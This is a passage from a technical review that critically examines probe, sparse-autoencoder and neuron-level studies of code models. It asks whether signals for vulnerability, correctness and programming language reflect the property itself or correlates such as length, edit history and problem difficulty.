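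Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues found a clearer case in models that process images and text (*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, 2026). They generated diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows and trained linear probes to answer questions such as what colour node A is. The model divides an image into small patches, and the probe receives the hidden state of one patch at a time. On some patches containing coloured nodes, the probe was right 100% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight colours.

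The probe gave the colour of whatever was in the patch without identifying node A, so it was correct whenever the patch happened to show node A. Other probes used the shape in the patch or its position. The hidden state did contain the colour, so the score was not a numerical error, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the hidden state linked that colour to node A.

To remove the shortcut, Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of diagrams without the node or arrow and trained the probe to output "not present" for them. A red patch could now come from a diagram with no node A, so local colour was no longer enough and the probe also needed evidence of the node. The suspicious scores disappeared. When the researchers moved node A to the other side of the diagram, the patches with high accuracy moved with it, as expected if the probe was now tracking the node.

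Suppose an analyst uses a probe to test whether a code model represents that a function checks an index before using it. If most functions with the check contain an `if` and most without it don't, the probe may only detect the keyword. The analyst could add functions whose `if` tests something unrelated, and functions that check the index through a helper and contain no `if`. If the probe still classified the functions correctly, that would be better evidence that the model represents the check.

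This remedy works only for shortcuts that the analyst has noticed. Yoshida and colleagues had reason to suspect one because their scores were implausibly high. But if a shortcut raised a code probe's accuracy from 70% to 85%, the result would look like an ordinary success, and the analyst might have no reason to look for a shortcut.

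## Whether probes for insecure or incorrect code read a correlate

In 2026 several groups trained probes to detect security flaws in code, and their results show how hard it is to distinguish a property from its correlates. Most of them used pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and the same function after a developer fixed the flaw. The two versions share a project, an author and nearly all of their text, so a probe can't tell them apart by identifying careless projects. But it can still learn anything else that fixes tend to change, such as a function's length or number of conditions.

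### Weakness types and vulnerable code

Security researchers classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weakness types. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, and CWE-787 is writing past the end of a buffer.

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on three sets of paired C functions. The sets contain 4,101, 1,618 and 423 pairs, and most of the detailed results come from the 1,618-pair set. To test whether hidden states reveal the type of weakness, the researchers averaged each vulnerable function's hidden states over its tokens and trained linear probes to distinguish two types at a time. The median AUROC was 0.877, but it was only 0.58 to 0.72 for pairs of similar memory errors. The same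 kind of probe reached at most 0.648 when distinguishing vulnerable functions from fixed ones, and a small nonlinear probe did no better.

The gap between 0.877 and 0.648 is less surprising given that the first task compares functions that do different things. Code open to SQL injection contains queries, and code with buffer overflows contains buffers, so a probe could identify the type of weakness from the subject of the code without representing any flaw. Melo and colleagues describe the first result as evidence about what the code does. If the type probe worked equally well on the fixed functions, which no longer have the weakness, that would confirm that it relies on the subject.

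### Ordered pairs in overlapping groups

Although the probe classified single functions poorly, Melo and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that orders most pairs correctly. If v̄ is the average hidden state of the vulnerable functions at some layer and s̄ is the average for the fixed ones, the direction is

d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖.

A pair counts as correctly ordered if (vᵢ − sᵢ) · d > 0, meaning the vulnerable version lies further along the direction d than its fix. Among pairs not used to compute d, 87–88% were correctly ordered from layer 3 to layer 23, and 70% at layer 27. The averages for different groups of models were between 83% and 86%, and the other two sets of functions gave similar results.

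A direction can score every vulnerable function above its own fixed version and still classify poorly. Suppose four fixed functions score 2, 5, 8 and 11 along the direction, and their vulnerable versions score 2.1, 5.1, 8.1 and 11.1. If each vulnerable function is compared with every fixed one, it scores higher in only 10 of the 16 combinations, so the AUROC is 0.625, and no cut-off separates the two groups.

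Normal distributions can reproduce both published figures. Suppose the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1, and a fix lowers a function's score by 0.54 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The score then falls in 88% of pairs, but the AUROC is 0.65 and a cut-off halfway between the two group averages classifies only 61% of functions correctly.

Melo and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is easier to recover as a relation between two programs than as a category. This is true of their probes, but it isn't evidence that the models compare programs, since each model processed one function at a time. The comparison comes from subtracting two hidden states, which cancels everything the vulnerable and fixed versions have in common. Any feature that changes slightly but consistently when code is fixed would produce the same pattern. For example, if most fixes add one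 `if` to functions that contain between zero and 50, counting `if` statements would identify the vulnerable version in most pairs but reveal almost nothing about whether a single function is vulnerable.

### Pairs split between training and test data

Researchers usually score a probe by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. When the data pairs vulnerable functions with their fixes, a random split often puts a vulnerable function in the training data and its fix in the test data.

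Leaks of this kind normally inflate scores, because a classifier can recognise a test example that nearly matches one it was trained on. Here they should lower scores, because a probe that has memorised a function as vulnerable will probably give the same, wrong label to its almost identical fix. Melo and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping both members of a pair in the same fold. They report that the choice of folds contributes 0.055 to the AUROC when the probe uses only the last token's hidden state, and 0.016 when it uses the average over tokens, but they don't make the direction of the change entirely clear. Averaging over tokens instead of using the last one matters more, at 0.117. These differences are large for a probe whose best score is only 0.148 above guessing.

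### The length control

In the set of 1,618 pairs, vulnerable functions are 20% longer on average than fixed ones, so the probe might only be measuring length. To check, Melo and colleagues used regression to predict the hidden states from the log of the character count, subtracted the predictions and retrained the probe. The best AUROC for each of the eight models was then between 0.64 and 0.66, essentially the same as before.

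This is good evidence that length doesn't explain how the probe classifies single functions. It is much weaker evidence about how the probe orders pairs, and the paper gives no figure for that after removing length. A fix that adds two lines to a 200-line function changes its length very little compared with how much functions differ from each other, so length would hardly help a classifier anyway. But those two lines are the only difference in length between the two versions in a pair, so a direction that responded even slightly to length would order them.

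The researchers also describe regressing out length separately for the vulnerable and fixed functions before recomputing the direction. If those regressions include a constant term, as regressions usually do, what remains averages zero in each group, leaving no direction to compute. The result would therefore depend on exactly what they subtracted.

### Before an edit, or vulnerable

Melo and colleagues do not rule out another explanation. In every pair, the vulnerable version is also the version before an edit, so the direction may partly reflect how code changes when developers revise it. Older code may lack error checks, use outdated function names or have fewer special cases, and a probe could learn these signs of age even if they are unrelated to the flaw.

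The direction's success across weakness types doesn't rule this out. A direction computed from one family of weaknesses correctly ordered 83.9% of pairs from other families on average, but only 70–75% when injection attacks were involved. A general representation of risk shared across families would explain this result, but so would developers fixing all kinds of flaws by adding a few lines.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, came closer to testing the alternatives. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of 67 models, using 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions and keeping each project's functions in a single fold. At the best layer, the probes ordered 76–83% of pairs correctly. A baseline that used only weighted word counts managed 73%. But the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so calling the shorter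 version vulnerable worked better than any of the probes. (The 20% average in the other study need not conflict with this, since a few patches that delete large blocks can outweigh many that add a line or two.)

To separate length from content, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at the 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. The median probe ordered 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the word counts. They take this as evidence that the probes use more than length. On the 125 pairs in which the fix removed code, the median probe got 55% right, close to guessing, and the word counts got 45%.

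The first comparison does not fully control for length, because matching made the differences in length smaller but did not balance their direction. The vulnerable version is longer in only 125 of the 1,000 pairs. Even if all 125 were among the 564 closely matched pairs, the fixed version would be longer in the other 439, or 78%. Calling the shorter version vulnerable would then do as well as the median probe, although the abstract reports a score of 0.5 for length on these pairs.

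The 125 pairs with deletions are more informative, because a probe that measured only length would get all of them wrong. The median probe got about half right, so the probes must respond to something else as well. They may combine real evidence of the flaw with a tendency to rate shorter code as flawed, so that the two roughly cancel when a fix deletes something. Or they may detect typical additions, such as checks for missing values, and have no signal to use when a fix adds none. Cichoń and Dmitruk favour the second kind of explanation and conclude that the probe depends on code that a patch adds.

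Such a probe would be partly right, because an added line like `if (n > sizeof(buf)) return -1;` may be what makes a function safe. But it would probably rate a function that never needed a check as risky, and it might rate one that checks the wrong variable as safe. A security team that used the probe to rank functions for review would be acting on a bias from the probe's training data, regardless of what the model had learned.

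### Probes compared with the model's own answers

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) reports both kinds of evidence, success on new weakness types and comparison with a model's answers. Wiryadi trained the probes on pairs of Python functions with four weakness types, including SQL injection, then tested them on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, in projects that the training data did not include. In 147 cases the fix changed a single function, which makes the vulnerable and fixed versions easy to compare.

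The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the vulnerable function scored higher than its fix. Guessing would give 50%. For the first three columns of figures, Wiryadi asked the same model whether the function was vulnerable and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

| Model | Question alone | With worked examples | With step-by-step reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8 | 44.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
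| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.6 | 35.4 | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| Devstral-Small | 48.6 | 45.6 | 53.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.3 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 63.4 |

The probe did better in every comparison, but its advantage over step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant for only one model, DeepSeek-Coder. The models' written answers were even less useful than the probabilities, because a model gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of cases. Cichoń and Dmitruk found a larger gap on C and C++ functions. For six models, the written verdicts ordered 50–57% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half, while the probes ordered about 81% correctly.

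Comparing the probe with the models' own answers isn't quite fair, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled fixes and the models didn't. The probe's better results therefore don't necessarily show that the models encode more about security than their answers reflect. If fixes in the probe's training data usually add a call that cleans the user's input, the probe can learn to detect such calls, even if the models have never associated them with the word "vulnerable".

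Wiryadi also tested the probes on vulnerabilities of the four types used in training. The probes for the two Qwen models ordered about 10 percentage points more pairs correctly than on the full set of 234 unfamiliar vulnerabilities, but for the other three models the difference was at most 3 points. So some of what the Qwen probes learned was specific to the training types, and the rest could be general in either of the ways already described.

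On single Python functions of the familiar types, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85, compared with the 0.648 that Melo and colleagues found in C. Vulnerability is therefore not always hard to recover as a category. The four types may be easier because their fixes often take a standard form, such as escaping special characters, which a probe can detect in a function on its own. In preliminary runs on the weakness types most common in C and C++, Wiryadi's probes did no better than chance, but differences in language, sample size or weakness type could explain this.

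### Correctness under changed data

A program's correctness is easier to check than its security because researchers can run tests. They can also create incorrect programs that differ from correct ones in controlled ways.

In earlier work, Ribeiro and others computed a direction for correctness by comparing each benchmark problem's reference solution with a failed attempt by a language model. The direction identified the correct program among four candidates in 41–63% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, against 25% for guessing. But the pairs differed in more than correctness. In one, the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The failed attempt uses the odd positions instead. It also has different variable names and a loop where the reference solution has a single expression.

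Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove these incidental differences. They made small changes to the reference solutions, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, and kept the versions that failed the tests. This produced 27,928 faulty programs for BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python tasks, and 4,566 for HumanEval, a set of simpler problems. They computed the direction for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using pairs of programs that differed only in the fault.

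The new direction separated held-out pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. When used to select the correct program from four independent candidates, it was right in 47.6% of cases on HumanEval, compared with 52.8% for a direction computed from the original pairs, and in only 19.6% on BigCodeBench, compared with 56.7%. Part of the drop on BigCodeBench came from using a layer that suited the artificial faults, but choosing the layer on BigCodeBench raised the result to only 32.9%.

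A direction that represented correctness in general should have worked on both kinds of incorrect program. The artificial faults may look odd, since few programmers would write `if True:` or return `None` from a function meant to calculate a sum, and a probe could be detecting that oddness. The original direction may also reflect who wrote the program, because the correct programs used to compute it were all reference solutions and the incorrect ones all came from language models. If the four candidates in the test also consist of one reference solution and three model-written programs, a direction that distinguishes the two sources would do well. A direction computed from reference solutions and altered copies of them could not capture that distinction, which would help explain why it did so badly.

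Ribeiro and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the faulty programs, changing names and structure while keeping the same fault. Adding these rewrites changed the results little. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 81.7% on BigCodeBench and 71.1% on HumanEval, and success with independent candidates was 19.0% and 48.5%, respectively. They conclude that the direction doesn't seem to depend on surface features. This is reasonable, but they rewrote only the incorrect programs. A more direct test would also rewrite correct programs and check that their scores stay the same.

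Even without artificial faults, the results depended heavily on how and where the researchers measured the direction. In one setting, averaging hidden states over the program gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token gave 48–54%. On HumanEval the last token was better, with 65–75% against 50–64%. Average success on BigCodeBench also fell when the researchers computed the direction from other sources of problems, from 52% to 35% with one source and to 22% with another, which is no better than guessing.

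### Difficult problems and incorrect programs

A probe for correctness can also score well by detecting which problems are hard. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. If a probe gives every program for the easy problem the same high score and every program for the hard one the same low score, its AUROC over all 20 programs is 0.90. Yet it cannot distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem.

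*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) found this happening in practice with Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten solutions per problem, and linear probes predicted which would pass the tests. The table compares probes that used the hidden state at three points: just before the model began writing the program, at the end of the program, and when the researchers later asked the model to judge it. The last column counts only comparisons between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

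| Model | Point at which the probe is applied | AUROC, all programs | AUROC, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Before writing | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder | End of program | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Judging | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss | Before writing | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss | End of program | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| gpt-oss | Judging | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well as one given the finished program, so the score of 0.891 must reflect how likely the model was to solve the problem. The gpt-oss results are better evidence of a signal about the programs themselves, because the AUROC for solutions to the same problem rose from 0.524 before the model wrote the program to about 0.78 afterward.

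Much of that advantage disappeared when the programming language changed. Campos and colleagues trained probes on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested them on new problems in another. The AUROC over all programs fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss. They also asked each model whether a program was correct and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as a score. The AUROC of that score hardly changed, going from 0.759 to 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.696 to 0.691 for gpt-oss, so for gpt-oss a trained probe was no better in a new language than asking the model. For solutions to the same problem, every method they tried had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 in the new language.

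Another possible correlate is the model's own judgement of an answer, since a model usually judges correct answers to be correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated this judgement from actual correctness in mathematics and factual recall, using cases where the model was confidently wrong about an answer. Directions computed in the usual way from correct and incorrect answers often ranked incorrect answers that the model accepted above correct ones that it rejected. The measured signals carried over to other question sets, but Lu concluded that this doesn't establish that they represent correctness. A similar test in code would compare faulty programs that a model accepts with working programs that it rejects.

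### Small changes to the prompt

Probes can also predict flaws in code that a model has yet to write. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tested three models in five languages, changing one or three characters, or replacing a single token, in the instructions for security-sensitive programming tasks. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder, so the program still worked but was vulnerable.

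The researchers then trained a separate set of probes for each task to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, whether the code would work and be secure. The average AUROC was about 0.70. It was 0.753 for flaws in handling input, where a secure program needs an extra check or cleaning step. It was 0.674 for insecure settings, where a secure program needs a different value, such as a stronger encryption algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the overall structure of a program before it starts writing but chooses individual values later. The results are consistent with this, although they sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand.

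These probes compared versions of the same task, so task difficulty can't explain their success. But the split between training and test data may have helped them. Each token had 18 altered versions, and the test set was a random 20% of the examples, so most tokens in the test set also appeared in altered form in the training set. At some positions, nearly all the alterations had the same effect on the program's security, so a probe could do well there by recognising which token had changed, without representing anything about the code to come. Unlike the two halves of a vulnerability pair, these near-duplicates often share a label, so this leak would raise the score. Putting all the alterations of a token in the same set, either training or test, would remove the leak.

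### Pairs that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to test a vulnerability probe is to run it on code before and after edits for which the competing explanations predict different results. The table shows which version should get the higher vulnerability score under each explanation.

| Edit | Probe detects vulnerability | Probe detects code before an edit | Probe detects shorter code |
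|---|---|---|---|
| Fix that adds a check | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier |
| Fix that removes code | Earlier | Earlier | Later |
| New code that introduces a flaw | Later | Earlier | Earlier |
| Harmless refactoring of equal length | Neither | Earlier | Neither |
| Harmless addition | Neither | Earlier | Earlier |

Most of the published evidence comes from fixes that add code, for which all three explanations predict the same result. Melo and colleagues suggest comparing fixes with refactorings, which reorganise code without changing its meaning, but they found little data for C, and the C++ collection they mention has only 16 examples. Automatic edits are easier to produce. For example, inserting `if (5 != 5) return;` adds a condition that protects nothing, so a probe that then rates the function as safer is responding to the form of a check rather than its effect. But automatic edits may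 not reproduce the habits that distinguish a developer's revised code from the original, so real refactorings would still be needed to test the explanation about edits.

Changes that introduced a flaw would be especially useful because the later version is the vulnerable one. Training on them and on fixes that remove code would also prevent a probe from relying on the order or length of the versions. The results may well be mixed. For example, if a direction ranked the earlier version as more vulnerable in 87% of fixes and also in 70% of harmless refactorings, much of its success would come from features of edited code, but it could still contain some information about the flaws.

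## Reading single neurons and sparse features

Training a probe requires labels, so an analyst must already suspect that a particular property matters, such as a program's project, author or length. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. The analyst works out what a feature responds to by looking at the programs in which it is active. Other researchers examine the code model's own neurons, which requires no additional training. A neuron is one unit of the small network in each layer, and it outputs one number for each token.

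### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers began using sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as Python syntax and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

From a hidden state x, the autoencoder computes an activation aᵢ for every feature i, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the hidden state as

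x̂ = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and b is a constant. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used autoencoders that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds λ for each active feature. Some other autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations instead.

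Suppose λ is 1 and a hidden state is (3, 4). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of 2. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5 can do the same with a penalty of 1. If this combination occurs often, training therefore favours giving it its own feature. The recurring pattern might be a `while` loop or one project's naming habits, and nobody has to think of it beforehand. Several features can also be active on the same token, whereas K-means puts each token in one cluster. An occurrence of `buf` could activate one feature for buffers and another for the project it came from.

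The penalty can also keep an association from showing up as a feature. If a feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, an activation of c reduces the error by c² and adds λ to the penalty, so the feature is worth using only when c² is greater than λ. A difference of 2 between two projects on a single number, which a probe could easily detect, would therefore be given a feature only if λ were below 4.

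### Features for incorrect programs

Tahimic and Cheng studied Gemma-2-2b, a small general-purpose model from Google, as it solved Python problems. Each prompt contained a description and three tests. The model wrote one program per problem, and 29.9% passed. Tahimic and Cheng used published autoencoders to record the features active at the last token of the prompt, and searched all 26 layers for the feature that best predicted failure.

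The feature's F1 score of 0.821, which the researchers cite as evidence of reliable error detection, is slightly lower than the score from flagging every program. About 70.1% of the programs failed, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.824. The feature flagged 98.5% of the failing programs, but only 70.3% of the programs it flagged failed, which is barely above the overall failure rate. Its AUROC of about 0.6 is a better summary of how well it predicts failure. The F1 score rose to 0.986 when the researchers made the model's output more random, but that would also happen if more programs failed.

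The feature can't have detected a fault in the code, because the model had not written any code yet. Its activation is the same for every program the model might write from a given prompt. At best, it predicts how likely the model is to fail on that problem. Campos and colleagues found that some correctness probes mostly measure that likelihood. Tahimic and Cheng did not control for problem difficulty or prompt length. They interpret the feature as an anomaly detector, partly because it makes tokens such as `None` more likely, but the tokens a feature promotes need not be the ones that activate it.

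Tahimic and Cheng tested whether such features affect the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs. They steered with the feature that was active most often on solved problems relative to unsolved ones. This fixed 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the working ones, or about 28 fixed and 44 broken in 1,000 programs with the same pass rate. They suggest steering only when the error-predicting feature flags a program, but at the reported threshold it flags nearly every program.

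They also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write the steering feature's direction into its hidden states. This broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature, so the output depends on the direction. However, the altered model produced comments or empty strings instead of code, so the direction may be necessary for writing any code, correct or not.

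Choosing features by their association with a label can mislead. The feature most typical of unsolved problems was active on a share of them 20.1 percentage points higher than its share of solved problems. But the tokens it promoted were mostly variants of "eight", and steering with it made the model repeat the digit 8.

### Bugs in Java functions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used features from two general models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, to distinguish buggy Java functions from their repaired versions. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the features whose activation differed most between the two versions.

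The best F1 score, 0.89, comes from a set of only 90 bugs. A fifth of the functions, about 36, served as test data, so one more mistake would lower the accuracy by nearly three points. Melo and colleagues tried every layer of both models and several numbers of features. If they chose the best combination by its score on the test functions, some of the 0.89 is luck. Their best scores on the other two sets are 0.76, on 488 real bugs, and 0.67, on 162 artificial ones. Since half the functions in each set are buggy, calling every function buggy would also score 0.67.

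Like the probes trained on security fixes, these features may respond to ordinary editing, because a feature ranks highly whenever its activation differs between the two versions, whether it rises or falls. One of the two features that Melo and colleagues present as examples is in Gemma's lowest layer, where hidden states still largely reflect individual tokens. It responds to tokens in conditional expressions, and many repairs change a condition.

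Classifiers trained on Gemma's features beat classifiers trained on word counts, so the features probably contain more than word frequencies. The researchers warn that the features may still reflect token statistics, because sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable-looking features even from an untrained network. They did not compare their own features with features from an untrained network.

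Sparse autoencoders are attractive for studying bias because they could find associations that nobody has labelled. Neither study tried this, because both used labels to choose their features.

### Cues in place of concepts

The main objection to interpreting features in this way is that a feature may respond to a cue that accompanies a concept rather than to the concept itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the sparsity penalty favours such cues. Text in which a model reasons step by step often contains words like "wait", which affect the hidden state in much the same way each time. The reasoning itself varies, so its effect is spread over many directions.

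In Ma and colleagues' simplified model, the autoencoder already has a feature for every relevant direction, and the directions are at right angles. The penalty is λ times the sum of the activations' sizes, so the best solution reduces each activation by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose λ is 0.4. A cue that contributes 1 along a single direction keeps an activation of 0.8. If the reasoning contributes the same total length over 400 directions, it adds only about 0.05 to each, which is below the cutoff of 0.2. Their theorem implies that less than 0.01% of the reasoning's squared length survives on average.

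They then tested features that seemed to detect reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with it into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, but these figures include weak responses, and each feature was classified using the most effective of several insertion methods. Between 23% and 66% responded strongly.

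For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning to keep it inactive. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The test is demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Running it on a feature with a known meaning would help show whether any feature could pass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model may represent reasoning across many features or in a feature that mixes reasoning with cues.

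In a code model, a feature that is active on vulnerable functions might respond to the name of `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking its length, but not to an unchecked copy written as a loop. To test this, an analyst could put `strcpy` in a comment in a safe function, then replace a real call in a vulnerable function with an equivalent loop.

For an analyst looking for spurious associations, though, a tendency to find cues is partly useful. A project's variable names, an author's template and an unusual arrangement of braces are all the kind of cue that the penalty preserves. But if the autoencoder drops most of what a detector represents about missing checks and keeps what it represents about `buf`, the features will make the detector look more dependent on names than it is.

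### Exposing and removing an unwanted cue

Research on image models shows that inspecting a model's internals can expose a cue nobody had labelled. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a method that maps combinations of neurons and shows what each represents. When the researchers examined how a model told woks from frying pans, they found that noodles counted as evidence for a wok. They tested this by adding noodles to the corner of images, which fooled the model 45% of the time.

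Sparse features can also help remove an unwanted cue. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers to determine what further training encourages. They often give higher scores to answers with headings and bullet points than to plain ones. The researchers had a language model write 500 pairs of answers, each pair giving the same content in a formatted and a plain version. They then selected ten features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions and set them to zero while the reward models scored new answers.

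After an intervention on ten autoencoder features, average accuracy across six models rose by 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of a benchmark, where style tends to mislead reward models, and overall performance held steady. Most of the features related to formatting were in layers 1 to 3. The intervention also replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which can change a score by itself, so only the gain beyond that effect is due to the ten features.

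Sun and colleagues started from a known bias, so their experiment shows how to remove a bias but not how to discover one. Their method could be adapted to a vulnerability detector by making pairs of functions that differ only in whether a variable is called `buf`, finding the features that change, and setting them to zero. If the detector depended on the name, it should then make fewer mistakes on safe functions that contain `buf` and still recognise real overflows.

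Published autoencoders are usually trained on a general model before it is fine-tuned, and they may work poorly on the fine-tuned version. Sun and colleagues found that the autoencoders they used reconstructed the reward models well only up to layer 9, after which the error rose sharply. Fine-tuning had probably changed the later layers. If a detector learned its bias while being fine-tuned on vulnerability labels, an autoencoder trained on the original model might have no feature for it.

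### Neurons for one programming language

Studies of single neurons in code models have mostly looked for neurons specific to one programming language. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often each neuron was active on text in English and eleven programming languages. They divided each neuron's twelve rates by their sum to get a distribution p, then computed its entropy, −Σ p log p. The entropy is near zero for a neuron active almost only on Rust and highest for one equally active on all twelve languages.

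They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss, which rises as its predictions get worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a language's neurons usually hurt that language most. The difference was smaller for C# and Java, whose representations closely resemble those of several other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, whose training was much more specialised on code, the method found hardly any effective neurons for individual programming languages.

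In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) found that the entropy method did not reliably pick out neurons that a model needs for a language. Removing the neurons it had selected for Java slightly raised Llama 3.1's success rate on Java problems, from 49.4% to 51.5%. They replaced entropy with a score that multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the loss gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the neuron would affect the loss. They count a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other.

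Removing these neurons had much larger effects. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 solved in at least one of three attempts. The last column is for random sets of the same size.

| Language | Neurons removed | Before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
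| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

The comparison with random sets is good evidence that the model uses these neurons, but they are not always exclusive to one language. Removing Llama's Python neurons also reduced its success rate in JavaScript from 40.9% to 9.2%. Removing the Python neurons from the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B barely affected its JavaScript performance.

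Yin and colleagues identified 4,656 Python neurons and 315 Go neurons in Llama. They attribute the imbalance to their score, which selects more neurons for languages that produce stronger activations, so it doesn't show that Llama favours Python. The counts also don't match how well a model performs in each language. Qwen solved 98.2% of the JavaScript problems, its best result, but had fewer neurons for JavaScript than for any other language.

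A model's preference for a programming language would appear when the prompt doesn't specify one. For example, a model asked for a program that sorts a list of names might nearly always write Python. Removing the Python neurons could show whether they contribute to that choice, provided the model could still write working programs and removing random neurons had less effect. Neither study tested this. Kargaran and colleagues measured how well models predict code in a given language, and Yin and colleagues measured how well they write it. Kargaran and colleagues suggest only that differences in how a model represents languages might introduce some bias in the code it generates. Calling even a strong preference for Python a bias would require a standard for when it is unwanted, since Python is often a reasonable default.

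### Shared neurons and a chance level

A bias in one language could extend to others if a model uses the same neurons for both. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops and return statements. For each pair, he identified the neurons in each language that responded to the construct and not just to its keyword. The neurons shared by both languages made up an average of 38.7% of the smaller set in DeepSeek-Coder and 19.9% in Qwen2.5-Coder. Wilam also removed construct-specific neurons from Qwen as it processed Python. This had a clear specific effect for four of the seven constructs he lists and a marginal one for two. For `break`, it had less effect than removing a random set of neurons.

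Wilam counts a pair as shared if the fraction is above 0.1, but the fraction expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets that each contain 20% of a layer's neurons would share about 20% of their members. The ratio between the two models is therefore hard to interpret without a chance level for each model.

In a later paper, Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, describes a way to give such readings a unit and a chance level. To find the neurons for Python's `for` loop, he generates prompts with `for` loops, prompts with the same word in other roles, such as in a comment, and a sample of ordinary code. If a neuron's activation on ordinary code has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, each activation x becomes

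z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀.

The neuron's reading is its average z-score on the loops minus its average z-score on the other uses of the word. Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary code, and averages 4.2 on loops and 3.2 on comments that contain the word. Its average z-scores are 2.4 and 0.4, so its reading is 2, meaning that its average activation is two standard deviations higher on the loops than on the comments.

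Wilam defines the carriers of a construct as the 5% of neurons with the highest readings. Two sets of carriers from separately generated prompts for the same loop overlap by about 87%, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In OpenCoder-1.5B, the carriers for the `for` loop and for the `for` inside a list comprehension overlap by about 25%, well above chance but far below the overlap for a single construct. Removing carriers raised the loss more than removing random neurons did for 14 of the 16 constructs tested on the final model.

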